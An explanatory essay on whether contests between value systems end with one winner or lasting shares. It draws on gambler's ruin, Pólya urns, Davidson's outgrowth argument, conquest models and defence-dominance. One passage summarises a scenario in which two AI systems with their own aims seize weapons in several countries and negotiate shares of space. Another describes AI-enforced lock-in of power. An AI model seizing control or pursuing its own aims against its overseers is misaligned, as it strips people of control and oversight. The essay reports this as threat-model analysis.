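# Contests between value systems over the long-run future: one winner or lasting shares, and the odds for each side

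## One winner or lasting shares: two questions and a simple model

People disagree about what the world should be like, and many try to bring it closer to their own view. A value system is a set of aims for the world that some agents, such as individuals, churches, parties or states, hold and promote. Influence is whatever lets an agent shape the future, including money, armies, followers, votes and technology. The balance of influence between value systems shifts over time, sometimes a long way. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have tried to work out where a contest between value systems leads if it runs long enough, and how much a side's prospects depend on its starting position.

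Suppose three sides have starting shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all influence. (Putting all influence on one scale is a simplification, since votes do not convert into tanks at any fixed rate, but the simple models require it.) The contest could end with one side holding everything, a winner-take-all outcome, or with all three holding roughly their starting shares, a proportional outcome. Mixed outcomes are also possible, with two survivors, or with three whose shares are very different from the starting ones.

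The second question is how much each side should expect to get. In a winner-take-all contest, this is its winning chance, the probability that it ends up with everything. For any kind of ending, it is the side's expected share, meaning its final share averaged over all the ways the contest might go, weighted by their probability. A side certain to keep 10 per cent has the same expected share as a side with a one-in-ten chance of winning a winner-take-all contest. Knowing whether a contest will end with one winner or lasting shares is therefore not enough to determine what each side should expect.

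Both questions come up in an example from Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats are lost. If the two sides fight for total control with equal resources, Tomasik gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning. More generally, he suggests that each side's chances might be roughly proportional to its resources, adjusted for its potential to grow. This conjecture needs a process that would produce those odds, and probability theory has an old model of one.

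### A fixed stock that changes hands

Suppose the world holds N units of influence and one side has a of them. At each step, that side either gains one unit from its rival, with probability p, or loses one to it, with probability q = 1 − p. The contest ends permanently when the side has all N units or none. This is the gambler's ruin problem. Sigman (2009) proves the standard results in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*.

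When the odds are even (p = q = 1/2), the contest is fair, meaning that no side's share is expected to rise or fall at any step. A side's chance of winning is then exactly its starting share, a/N. Each step adds on average as much as it takes away, so the side's average holding stays at a however long the game lasts. The game is certain to end, and the side then holds N units with probability P and zero otherwise, so its average holding is P × N. This must equal a, so P = a/N. A side that starts with 10 units out of 100 has a one in ten chance of winning.

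The argument does not depend on the size of the bets or the choice of opponents, so it applies more widely than the coin-flipping story suggests. *All In* (2024) covers three players who stake as much as they can on every flip, rather than one unit. With stacks of x, y and z, the first player still wins with probability x/(x + y + z). *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) gives the same result for three or more players when a random pair flips a fair coin for one unit each round. The pairing need not be random, because a fair flip leaves a player's average holding unchanged whoever the opponent is. So in the example, the sides win with probability 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

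Diaconis and Ethier apply their model to a real poker table with nearly these proportions. When three players remained in the main event of the 2019 World Series of Poker, they held about 63, 23 and 13 per cent of the chips. The model's probabilities for the six possible orders of elimination give the leader a 63.5 per cent chance of winning, equal to his share of the chips. He did win, but one tournament can't test the model, and the calculation assumes that the game is fair, which a test would have to establish.

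Each side's chance of winning follows simply from its starting share, but many other odds do not. For example, there is no simple formula for the chance of going out first, and *All In* reports cases where a player could lower that chance by throwing chips away. The calculation is therefore harder for anyone who cares about surviving a while rather than winning.

The average time until one side wins is easier to calculate. *Classical (and Useful) Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, gives the average length of a fair two-sided contest as a(N − a) steps, which is 900 steps for 10 units against 90. For three sides with A, B and C units, formulas collected by Diaconis and Ethier give an average of 3ABC/(A + B + C) steps to the first elimination and AB + AC + BC steps to the last. With 60, 30 and 10 units, these come to 540 and 2,700 steps. Two sides therefore remain for about four fifths of the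 contest's average length, although the process is certain to leave only one. Even a long coexistence is weak evidence that shares will last.

Biologists reached the same arithmetic by studying populations. In the Moran process, which P. A. P. Moran introduced in 1958, a population has a fixed size N. At each step one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another individual. Chance alone eventually leaves a single type. *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo, 2015) reviews the proof that a new type, starting with one individual and no better or worse than the rest, takes over with probability 1/N. The individuals could also be followers of different creeds, with another follower's child or convert replacing each one who dies or lapses.

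### A small edge at every step

Now let the odds be uneven. Sigman's derivation compares neighbouring positions. Each further unit a side holds raises its winning chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. At even odds every unit is worth the same, and the winning chance climbs in a straight line. For a favoured side the first few units are worth the most, because they keep it alive long enough for its edge to work. For a side with the odds against it the last few units are worth the most. Adding up the increments gives the winning chance:

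(1 − (q/p)^a) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

Small departures from even odds have large effects. The table gives the formula's results for a side that holds 10, 30 or 60 of 100 units against a single opponent that holds the rest.

| Units held | Wins 49% of steps | Wins 50% of steps | Wins 51% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 10% | 34% |
| 30 | 4.3% | 30% | 71% |
| 60 | 19% | 60% | 93% |

An edge of one percentage point per step more than triples the small side's chance of winning if it has the edge, and cuts that chance to less than a tenth of its former value if its opponent does. A side that begins with a clear majority will usually lose if it wins only 49 steps in every hundred. The claim that winning chances equal starting shares therefore depends on the steps being almost exactly even. An edge this small is also hard to detect. Over 900 flips of a fair coin, luck typically moves the proportion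 of heads by about 1.7 percentage points, so a record of that length could not reliably separate a fair contest from one that the small side has a 34 per cent chance of winning.

A small edge matters more when influence changes hands in smaller units, because the contest then takes more steps. Unit size makes no difference if the contest is fair. If there are only ten blocks of influence and the small side holds one, winning 51 per cent of the steps raises its chance of winning the contest only from 10 to about 12 per cent. If the units are ten times finer than in the table, so that it holds 100 out of 1,000, the same edge raises its chance to 98 per cent. Each side's chance therefore stays close to its starting share when a few great battles decide the contest, but thousands of small conversions, sales or elections favour whichever side has the edge, almost regardless of the starting shares.

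The opponent's size, however, hardly matters to a side with an edge. Sigman also works out the case of a rival with unlimited resources. Against such a rival, a side with 10 units that wins 51 per cent of steps survives for ever with probability 1 − (q/p)^10, or about 33 per cent, barely below its chance against 90 units. If it wins half the steps or fewer, its ruin is certain.

The Moran process has the same formula, with 1/r in place of q/p, where r is the reproduction rate of one type relative to the other. Winning 51 per cent of steps corresponds to a reproduction rate about 4 per cent higher. The odds can also vary with a side's size, which is the subject of the literature on returns to size. *Moran Process*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a reading group of four students in which three cite a textbook, one cites a new preprint, and each gains from citing what the others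 cite. The preprint faces odds of two to one against at first, and favourable odds once a second student cites it. Its chance of taking over the group is 2/9, or 22 per cent, a little under its initial 25 per cent share.

### A growing stock

In all these models the total is fixed, so one side's gain is another's loss. But total influence can also grow, because new land is farmed, new people are born and new industries appear, and someone's values direct each of them. The simplest model of this kind is the Pólya urn, which dates from a 1923 paper by Eggenberger and Pólya. An urn holds balls of several colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If each colour is a side and each ball is a unit of influence, every new unit goes to a side with probability equal to that side's current share, and no side ever loses one.

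This contest is also fair, because a side's expected share never changes, just as with the fixed stock. Suppose a side holds 30 units out of 100. After the next step it holds 31 out of 101 with probability 0.3, or 30 out of 101 with probability 0.7. Its expected share is 30.3/101, which is still 30 per cent.

The ending is quite different, because the share settles to a random limit. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that if the urn starts with *a* balls of one colour and *b* of the other, this limit follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. For a side that starts with 30 balls against 70, the final share averages 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and lies between 21 and 39 per cent in roughly 19 cases out of 20. The same thing happens with three or more colours, and *Vertex-reinforced random walk on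 arbitrary graphs* includes a short proof that every colour's final share is above zero. In the three-way example, the side that starts with 10 per cent ends with 10 per cent on average, give or take 3 points.

The shares in the urn settle down because each new unit is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. The 101st unit can raise the 30 per cent side's share by 0.7 of a point. Once the urn holds 10,000 units, one more moves the share by less than a hundredth of a point. In the fixed stock, a unit is always worth one point out of a hundred, so the shares keep fluctuating until one side holds everything. Both processes give the 30 per cent side an expected share of 30 per cent, but in the fixed stock that side has a 30 per cent chance of ending with everything and a 70 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The standard deviation of its final share is therefore 46 points, ten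 times that of the urn.

The urn stays closer to its starting shares when the initial influence is large compared with what each step adds. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the result for an urn that gains several balls of the drawn colour at a time. If each draw adds ten balls, a start of 30 against 70 behaves like a start of 3 against 7, and the standard deviation of the final share rises to almost 14 points. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one per draw, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Proportional outcomes are therefore typical only for contests that are already well under way. In a young contest, the early draws can lead to almost any final share for a side, though on average that share still equals its starting share.

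Lasting shares need not depend on the starting shares. Pemantle describes a 1949 variant by Bernard Friedman in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the urn ends up half and half, whatever it held at first. A contest in which each side's gains also added some support for the other would have no winner, and a side that began with 10 per cent could expect to end up with 50.

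### Why every gain in the odds has a loser

If exactly one side ends up with everything, the sides' winning chances add up to one, and so do their starting shares. A side can therefore have a winning chance above its share only if some other side has one below its own. The side with 10 units that wins 51 per cent of its steps has a 34 per cent chance of winning, 24 points above its share, so its rival's chance is 66 per cent, 24 points below its share of 90 per cent. The same holds for expected final shares, because final shares add up to one however the contest ends.

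This bookkeeping rules out some combinations of belief, though it doesn't show which side gains. Three sides cannot all be right that their prospects are better than their present position. Anyone who argues that small sides do better than their share is also arguing that some larger side does worse, and so needs to explain what holds the larger side back.

*Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011) uses the same bookkeeping to prove a result about n equally fit individuals on a network where offspring can replace only neighbours. If each individual has its own colour, one colour is certain to take over eventually, so the n chances add up to one and average 1/n whatever the shape of the network. Individual chances can be far from that average. For a star with one individual at the centre and ten around it, equations from Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues give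 each outer individual a 9.9 per cent chance of taking over and the central one a 1 per cent chance, because every birth on the rim replaces the individual at the centre. Sides that start with equal shares and reproduce equally well can therefore have unequal chances if they occupy different positions.

The sum has to include every value system that might win, even those that may not exist yet. A value system that nobody holds at the start has a starting share of zero but can still take over later. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* uses a Moran process in which new genetic types keep arising by mutation. Each new type starts as one individual and, if it has no advantage or handicap, takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. Over a long enough run, the population moves from type to type, and its probability of being in any one of them no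 longer depends on where it started. If new value systems arise in a similar way, the original three sides might have winning chances of, say, 57, 28 and 10 per cent, with 5 per cent for newcomers. Two of the original sides would then have winning chances below their starting shares, and the third's would equal its share.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

Whether newcomers and reversals remain possible depends on lock-in. Economists have used this word for the urn's tendency to settle on a share determined by early accidents, as Pemantle notes. Writers on the long-term future use it more broadly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, a study of whether artificial general intelligence would make very stable institutions feasible. They say an important feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty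 about it before then and much less afterwards, when far fewer possibilities have a non-negligible probability. They use the term global value lock-in for an event that greatly narrows the set of value systems that could end up guiding powerful actors.

This definition of lock-in doesn't require a single winner. One of their examples is human extinction. In another, many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, after which no common authority over them can ever form, so the world would permanently have many sides.

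The definition fits both of the simple models. In the three-sided contest over a fixed stock, the first elimination is a lock-in event, because it permanently removes one of the three possible winners without deciding between the other two. The urn has no such moment, because uncertainty about the final share shrinks gradually. When one side holds 30 of the urn's 100 units, the uncertainty about its final share is 4.6 percentage points. This falls to about 1.5 points when the urn has grown to 1,000 units, and to less than half a point at 10,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that stability may build up over hundreds of years, with no sharp point at which the values became fixed.

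They chose a probabilistic definition of lock-in over the one that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Under Ord's definition, it can be unclear who must be unable to make the change, for instance when the people or machines in charge could change course but have been built or brought up never to want to. The probabilistic definition avoids that difficulty, but they acknowledge that it puts a ruler's rash decision to freeze society in the same class as the settled opinion of a society that has thought for a long time, remains open to argument and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

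## Why one side might end up with everything

In the fixed-stock models, a side that reaches zero can never return, and the remaining sides can still reach zero at a later step. This is the simplest reason to expect a single winner, and it applies even if nobody is aiming for total victory.

### Survival has to be renewed

Suppose that in every generation each of three sides has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently eliminated, independently of the others. Any one side then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations, but the chance that all three last that long is only about 5 per cent. If only rivals can eliminate a side, the eliminations stop once one side is left.

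The philosopher William MacAskill gives historical cases of one religious group suppressing another in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. English Protestantism could recover because many Protestants had survived Mary's persecution, whereas no Cathars were left to revive Catharism.

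Unlike a bankrupt gambler, a value system can come back, since later generations may find it in books or think of it again. The risk of elimination may also fall over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves in each generation, a side has a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But a slow decline isn't enough. If the risk is 1 in 100 in the first generation, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the side has an even chance of lasting 99 generations and no chance of lasting for ever. Anyone who expects several sides to keep their shares indefinitely therefore needs a reason to think the risks would fall quickly.

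### A lead that compounds

One side could also end up with nearly everything, without anyone else losing anything, if larger sides grow faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce almost all of the world's output. That country would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Davidson is interested in this route because it requires no aggression and breaks no international norm. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

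Ordinary economic growth doesn't have this effect. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same percentage rate, it will always be eight times the size. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output still. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. (Most economists, he notes, don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.) He illustrates the idea with the equation

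Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. At time 1/(kY₀) the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite, a point that mathematicians call a singularity. No real economy could get there, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits set in.

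If two countries with outputs of 60 and 40 have the same k and neither trade nor learn from each other, the larger one reaches its singularity first. The table shows both countries' outputs leading up to it.

| Time, as a share of the leader's time to singularity | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
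| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower nearly triples its output but still ends up with 2 per cent. Both countries move along the same path, with the leader ahead by a fixed length of time, so the leader's share rises as growth speeds up. A footnote in the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives an example with the same starting ratio. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, an economy 50 per cent larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, or a factor of 128, and the leader produces more than 99 per cent of the total.

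Each side in the Pólya urn grows on average in proportion to its size, but under Davidson's equation it grows in proportion to the square of its size. Under that equation, the leader gets 69 per cent of the growth at the start and a rising share after that.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

The table is based on each country growing by itself, but countries that trade extensively grow more like a single large economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade as a bloc with three quarters of world output and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output at the start. A side with 60 per cent meets that condition even if its rivals, with 30 and 10 per cent, unite. A side with 45 per cent, facing rivals with 30 and 25, would outgrow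 them if all three stayed apart but fall behind if the other two formed a bloc.

Davidson doubts that a leader with less than half of world output could bargain its way over that threshold. If the US, with a quarter of world output, refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so it has little bargaining power. But he thinks AI could lift a country over the threshold directly. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 73 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The British precedent supports this only weakly, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half. Davidson's other candidate, the US together with its allies, already produces more than half of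 world output.

A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced computer chips, for example, depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to recreate their work. Davidson replies that the break would hurt everyone. If output fell by a factor of three everywhere, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and with output doubling every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that let it keep pulling ahead. This reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while its rivals' fell only from 40 to 20, it would lose its lead.

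The objection that worries Davidson most is that technology spreads. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, so countries behind the frontier can catch up. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century largely because they could copy. AI may be no harder to copy than earlier technologies. Davidson thinks a graph published when OpenAI announced its o1 model, showing how performance improved with more computation, made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers of chips or robots can also take them apart to learn how they work.

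The leader's own companies would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Competing American firms would therefore sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and AI systems would teach German workers to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. Each sale would make the seller richer but raise the rest of the world's future share, so a government trying to outgrow the world would have to forbid sales that its own firms wanted to make. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, or the US and its allies making it to outgrow authoritarian countries, and he regards export controls on AI chips as a first step towards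 this.

Copying can be added to the equation by assuming that it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the two countries' growth rates. If it closes the whole gap, both grow at the leader's rate and the split stays at 60 to 40. If it closes nine tenths, the leader has 64 per cent after its output has grown a hundredfold. If it closes half, the leader has 86 per cent by then, compared with 98 per cent with no copying. The leader would still reach 98 per cent with half the gap closed, but only after its output had grown ten-thousandfold. So partial copying doesn't prevent dominance in this model, but it might delay it until growth runs into physical limits.

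The last objection is that a group that excludes others could then exclude some of its own members. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Seven rounds would leave two people. If everyone foresaw this, they might prefer a rule against excluding anybody.

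Davidson gives four reasons why this fear might not deter a bloc. People stage coups even though a coup sets a precedent for the next one, a shared ideology may keep the members together, AI might allow them to make binding promises, and a single country's government can stop parts of it from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. Joining the bloc also raises a person's expected share. A member of the first 51 who is as likely as the others to survive each later round has an expected share of 1/51, nearly double the original 1/100, so only people who dislike the gamble would be put off. In a contest between value systems, though, the point about ideology assumes that the winners will keep agreeing. If they fall out over doctrine, the exclusions could start again.

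### Unclaimed resources

Even an overwhelming economic lead might be temporary. Davidson expects a leader to eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, after which the others would catch up. To keep its position, the leader would have to use its lead to acquire something latecomers could not reproduce.

He suggests the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle multiply its output by about a billion, if raw materials allowed. Suppose a country that has 90 per cent of world output because of a technological lead claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy. Its share stays the same, but no longer depends on staying ahead in technology. The other countries could keep all their land on Earth with almost no effect on the totals.

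It is less clear whether such a grab could also increase a leader's share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if the others foresaw that losing this race would leave them at its mercy. But the first to arrive might be able to claim nearly everything, or the leader might calm the others' fears by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. Davidson leaves the question open, so his argument gives more reason to think that a large lead would last than that a modest one would grow into total control.

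### How small a leader could be

The threshold of one half applies when everyone has the same technology. A side whose technology is far enough ahead might start with much less. Davidson considers the extreme case of a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital (factories, machines, infrastructure) than the rest of the world combined. He estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it, or 0.25%, and could double that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

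The outcome depends on the doubling time. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after the arrival of AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if no one else's wealth grew. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI. He still considers the outcome unlikely, since a government would have strong reasons to step in.

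The discussion below the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* centers on the same uncertainty. One commenter, who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else. It would need a head start of years, or perhaps only months, while AI is improving itself, and the rest of the world would have to not attack or blockade it. He reasons that rivals can copy only at human speed. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal while its rivals still take months to dismantle and reproduce each new product, what they learn will be obsolete by the time they can use it. At that pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress.

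Davidson replies that copying should speed up too. Goods would move between countries faster, and engineers in other countries would have their own AI systems. Those systems could work from a finished product, which would be easier than inventing one. The two disagreed partly because they had different scenarios in mind. The commenter imagined that only one country had superhuman AI, while Davidson imagined that the US led China by six months and that both countries' systems were in use across Europe.

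After working through the numbers, Davidson agreed that German firms using Chinese AI might be unable to overcome a six-month lead while AI was improving at its fastest. But if that improvement slowed with years of factory and robot building still to come, the followers would soon have AI almost as good as the leader's, and time to use it. The commenter expects the two phases to overlap, with industry growing so fast that the leader passes half of world production before anyone catches up. Nobody has observed either phase, so the minimum size for a winner could be anything from a majority of the world economy to a small country or a single firm.

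### Models of conquest

Davidson sets war aside, but some economists have built models around it. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) describes a game between rulers who each have a kingdom and a stock of resources. Each ruler wants to end up controlling as much as possible on average. In each round, one ruler is chosen at random and can attack one or more neighbours in succession, using all his resources each time. If he stays at peace instead, the chance to attack passes to another ruler. The winner of a fight takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders with other kingdoms, and the loser is out of the game. Play ends when no remaining ruler wants to attack.

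The result of each fight depends on a contest success function, a formula that turns the two rulers' resources into their chances of winning. The one that Dziubiński and colleagues use most often gives a ruler with resources x against an opponent with y a chance of

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

where γ measures how much superior resources count. If γ is 1, a ruler with 60 beats a ruler with 40 in 60 per cent of fights, and his average holding stays at 60. If γ is 2, he wins 69 per cent of the time, and fighting raises his average holding from 60 to 69.

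Their main theorem is that if fighting favours the richer side in this way, and a chain of neighbours links every kingdom to every other, the game always ends with a hegemon, a single power strong enough to impose its will on all others. While three or more rulers remain, all of them, even the poorest, attack at the first opportunity. The richest ruler wants to fight to the finish because each fight increases his holdings on average. The others know this, so they attack now rather than face a larger enemy later.

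The three-way example shows why each side is under pressure to attack rather than wait. Suppose γ is 2 and sides of size 60, 30 and 10 all border one another. The largest has an 82 per cent chance of winning if it attacks the smallest and then the middle one, but 69 per cent if it waits for them to fight each other and then faces a combined kingdom of 40. The smallest has a 3 per cent chance if it attacks the middle one and then the largest, but only about 1 per cent if it waits and faces a kingdom of 90. If each side is equally likely to get the first chance to attack, their overall chances of winning are 73.6, 23.6 and 2.8 per cent, so the largest side's chance is well above its share and the other two sides' chances are below theirs.

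A leader with less than half can do much worse. Suppose the shares are 45, 30 and 25, and γ is so high that the stronger side almost always wins. If the largest side moves first, it defeats the other two in turn. If the middle side moves first, it absorbs the smallest and then, with 55, beats the largest. If the smallest moves first, its best hope is to attack the middle side, but it will almost certainly lose, again leaving the middle side with 55. The middle side therefore wins in two of the three cases and the largest in only one. Dziubiński and colleagues similarly find that conquest tends to shift resources from the richest and poorest kingdoms towards those in between. Position matters too, because a ruler with only weak neighbours can grow before facing a strong one.

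If γ is below 1, fighting favours the poorer side, and the prediction of a single empire is much less secure. Rulers then prefer to wait until their rivals have fought one another, and peace can last because each ruler knows that one war would set off all the others. But if one kingdom is rich enough, everyone attacks it, and the game again ends with one ruler. Defensive alliances and heavy losses in war can also stop conquest before a single empire forms.

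Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence on which kind of contest success function is realistic. They cite the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued from the Napoleonic wars that an army with twice its opponent's numbers almost never lost a battle. This would suggest a γ well over 2, since at 2 an army twice as large still loses one battle in five. But an army that wins its battles may still be unable to conquer a country or hold it.

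In that game a defeated ruler never returns. *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* (Levine and Modica, 2012), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, derives a form of hegemony without this assumption. Its model has many identical plots of land. The people on each plot settle into stable customs, and plots with compatible customs form a society. A society's strength is its total free resources, meaning the output left after covering subsistence, the incentives needed to keep people producing, and other claims such as elite consumption. Occasionally a conflict or an accident overturns a plot's customs, and its people try new ones until they settle again. Any way of life can therefore reappear, even after it has vanished everywhere.

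If there are enough plots and disruptions are rare, the society with the most free resources per plot, among those that try to expand, holds all the land most of the time. Societies that don't try to expand lose out in the long run, however strong they are, because they make no effort to win back lost land. A long enough run of bad luck will bring down any society, but one that takes more bad luck to overthrow lasts far longer. Suppose one society falls only after three misfortunes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another after two. The first lasts about a million periods and the second about 10,000, so if they alternate, the first is in power 99 per cent of the time. Starting shares don't affect these long-run proportions.

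The model better explains which society would dominate than why one must. Levine and Modica assume that an expansionary society with at least as many free resources as a rival always has an appreciable chance of disrupting it. As they point out, this assumption rules out a long coexistence of several expansionary societies from the start. They also measure strength on a single scale, so no society can be good at defence and bad at attack. In a later paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, they find that societies tend toward hegemony when outsiders have little influence. The hegemons in that paper tax too heavily and pay officials too much, and are most likely to fall to bands of fanatics who pursue power regardless of their members' own interests.

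### Making a victory permanent

MacAskill argues that technology could remove most of the things that have brought dominant powers down. Rulers have always died, and they could not determine the next generation's values or rely on institutions to stay faithful to their aims. With AGI, he thinks, a hegemon could write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it, and give that system authority over an army and police force of machines. The hegemon could store copies of the original system in several places to protect it against destruction, and reload one to check that later systems had not drifted from their purpose. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design new people and AI systems to share their values. Once nothing important was left to invent, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

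A regime could pass the point of no return long before anyone had the means to hold power for ever. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. The regime then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If every period lasted ten years, with the same risk in each, its chance of lasting that long would be practically nil. Even with doubling periods, a 10 per cent risk that never shrinks will eventually bring the regime down. If the risk also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on,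 the regime has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A permanent regime therefore needs each period to be safer than the last as well as longer, and it is an open question whether real rulers could manage this.

MacAskill thinks that people who gained power would at least try to keep it. Such attempts are common throughout history, and whatever people value, they have a reason to stay in a position to promote it. He also expects AI progress to be fast enough for a small lead to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. But a world dictator might later give up power or change his mind after long reflection, though MacAskill thinks that someone who never has to answer a critic is less likely to reflect. Several governments could also entrench themselves by the same methods if defence-dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, kept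 them safe from one another.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) shows how a contest that seems to be heading for a single winner might end in a division. In its scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI research, and China is about six months behind. Two of the American companies merge, and the US government then transfers most of the third's computing power to them. Meanwhile, two AI systems with aims of their own, one American in origin and one Chinese, gain control of weapons in several countries. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect the American side's greater computing power to leave them hopelessly behind soon.

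They therefore offer a deal while they still have bargaining power. The Chinese system would get half of outer space, the other system a quarter, and the US and its allies the remaining quarter. The American side would probably win an all-out war, but it accepts because the war would be so destructive and because it prefers a certain small share to the risk of losing everything. The scenario's author says he can just as easily imagine a breakdown into world war, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that the US might instead have kept racing and won everything. To enforce the division, the three AI systems design a fourth, more powerful than any of them, which ends up running on most of the world's AI chips. A single power then controls the world, but three sets of values keep their shares of the future.

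## Why several sides might keep their shares

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a single power enforces the division. Shares could also last without an enforcer under defence-dominance, when seizing a share takes far more resources than holding it. The fixed-stock models assume that units keep changing hands until one side has them all. Under strong defence-dominance, units would stop changing hands, and the sides could keep whatever shares they had by then indefinitely.

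A small side could be safe from a much larger one if attacking takes far more resources than defending. Suppose an attacker must use nine units of resources to overcome each unit that a defender puts into its defences. If a side with 10 units puts one into defence, an attacker would have to use nine units to take at most the other nine, so conquest would bring no net gain, however big the attacker is. But a rival with 60 units would still have enough to conquer the small side, and might do so if it wanted that side gone badly enough. To be safe from a rival willing to use all 60, the small side would have to put almost seven of its 10 units into defence.

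Some rivals might be determined enough to strip others of resources even at a loss. In an 80,000 Hours interview from October 2023, the futurist Anders Sandberg imagines a civilisation of radical negative utilitarians, for whom reducing suffering matters above all. They would have a reason to do this if their neighbours' way of life caused pain.

A side that can't stop an attack may still be able to deter one. In a note in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as defence-dominant, because even a far stronger state will hesitate to attack a country that can retaliate with them.

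### Distance as a defence

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are defence-dominant, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years, and the defender could probably see them coming well in advance. The attacker couldn't aim accurately from home, because it would see only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. The defender could also surround its system with dust, since anything that hit even a speck at close to the speed of light would cause a violent explosion. Or it could threaten to ruin its own resources, leaving nothing worth taking.

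How much warning a defender gets depends on the attackers' distance and speed. Light from the launch arrives before the attackers do, and a defender watching for it has the time between the two arrivals to prepare. For a target ten light-years away, that is about 13 months if the attackers travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and 37 days at 99 per cent. For a target in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, attackers travelling at 99 per cent would still arrive 25,000 years after the light.

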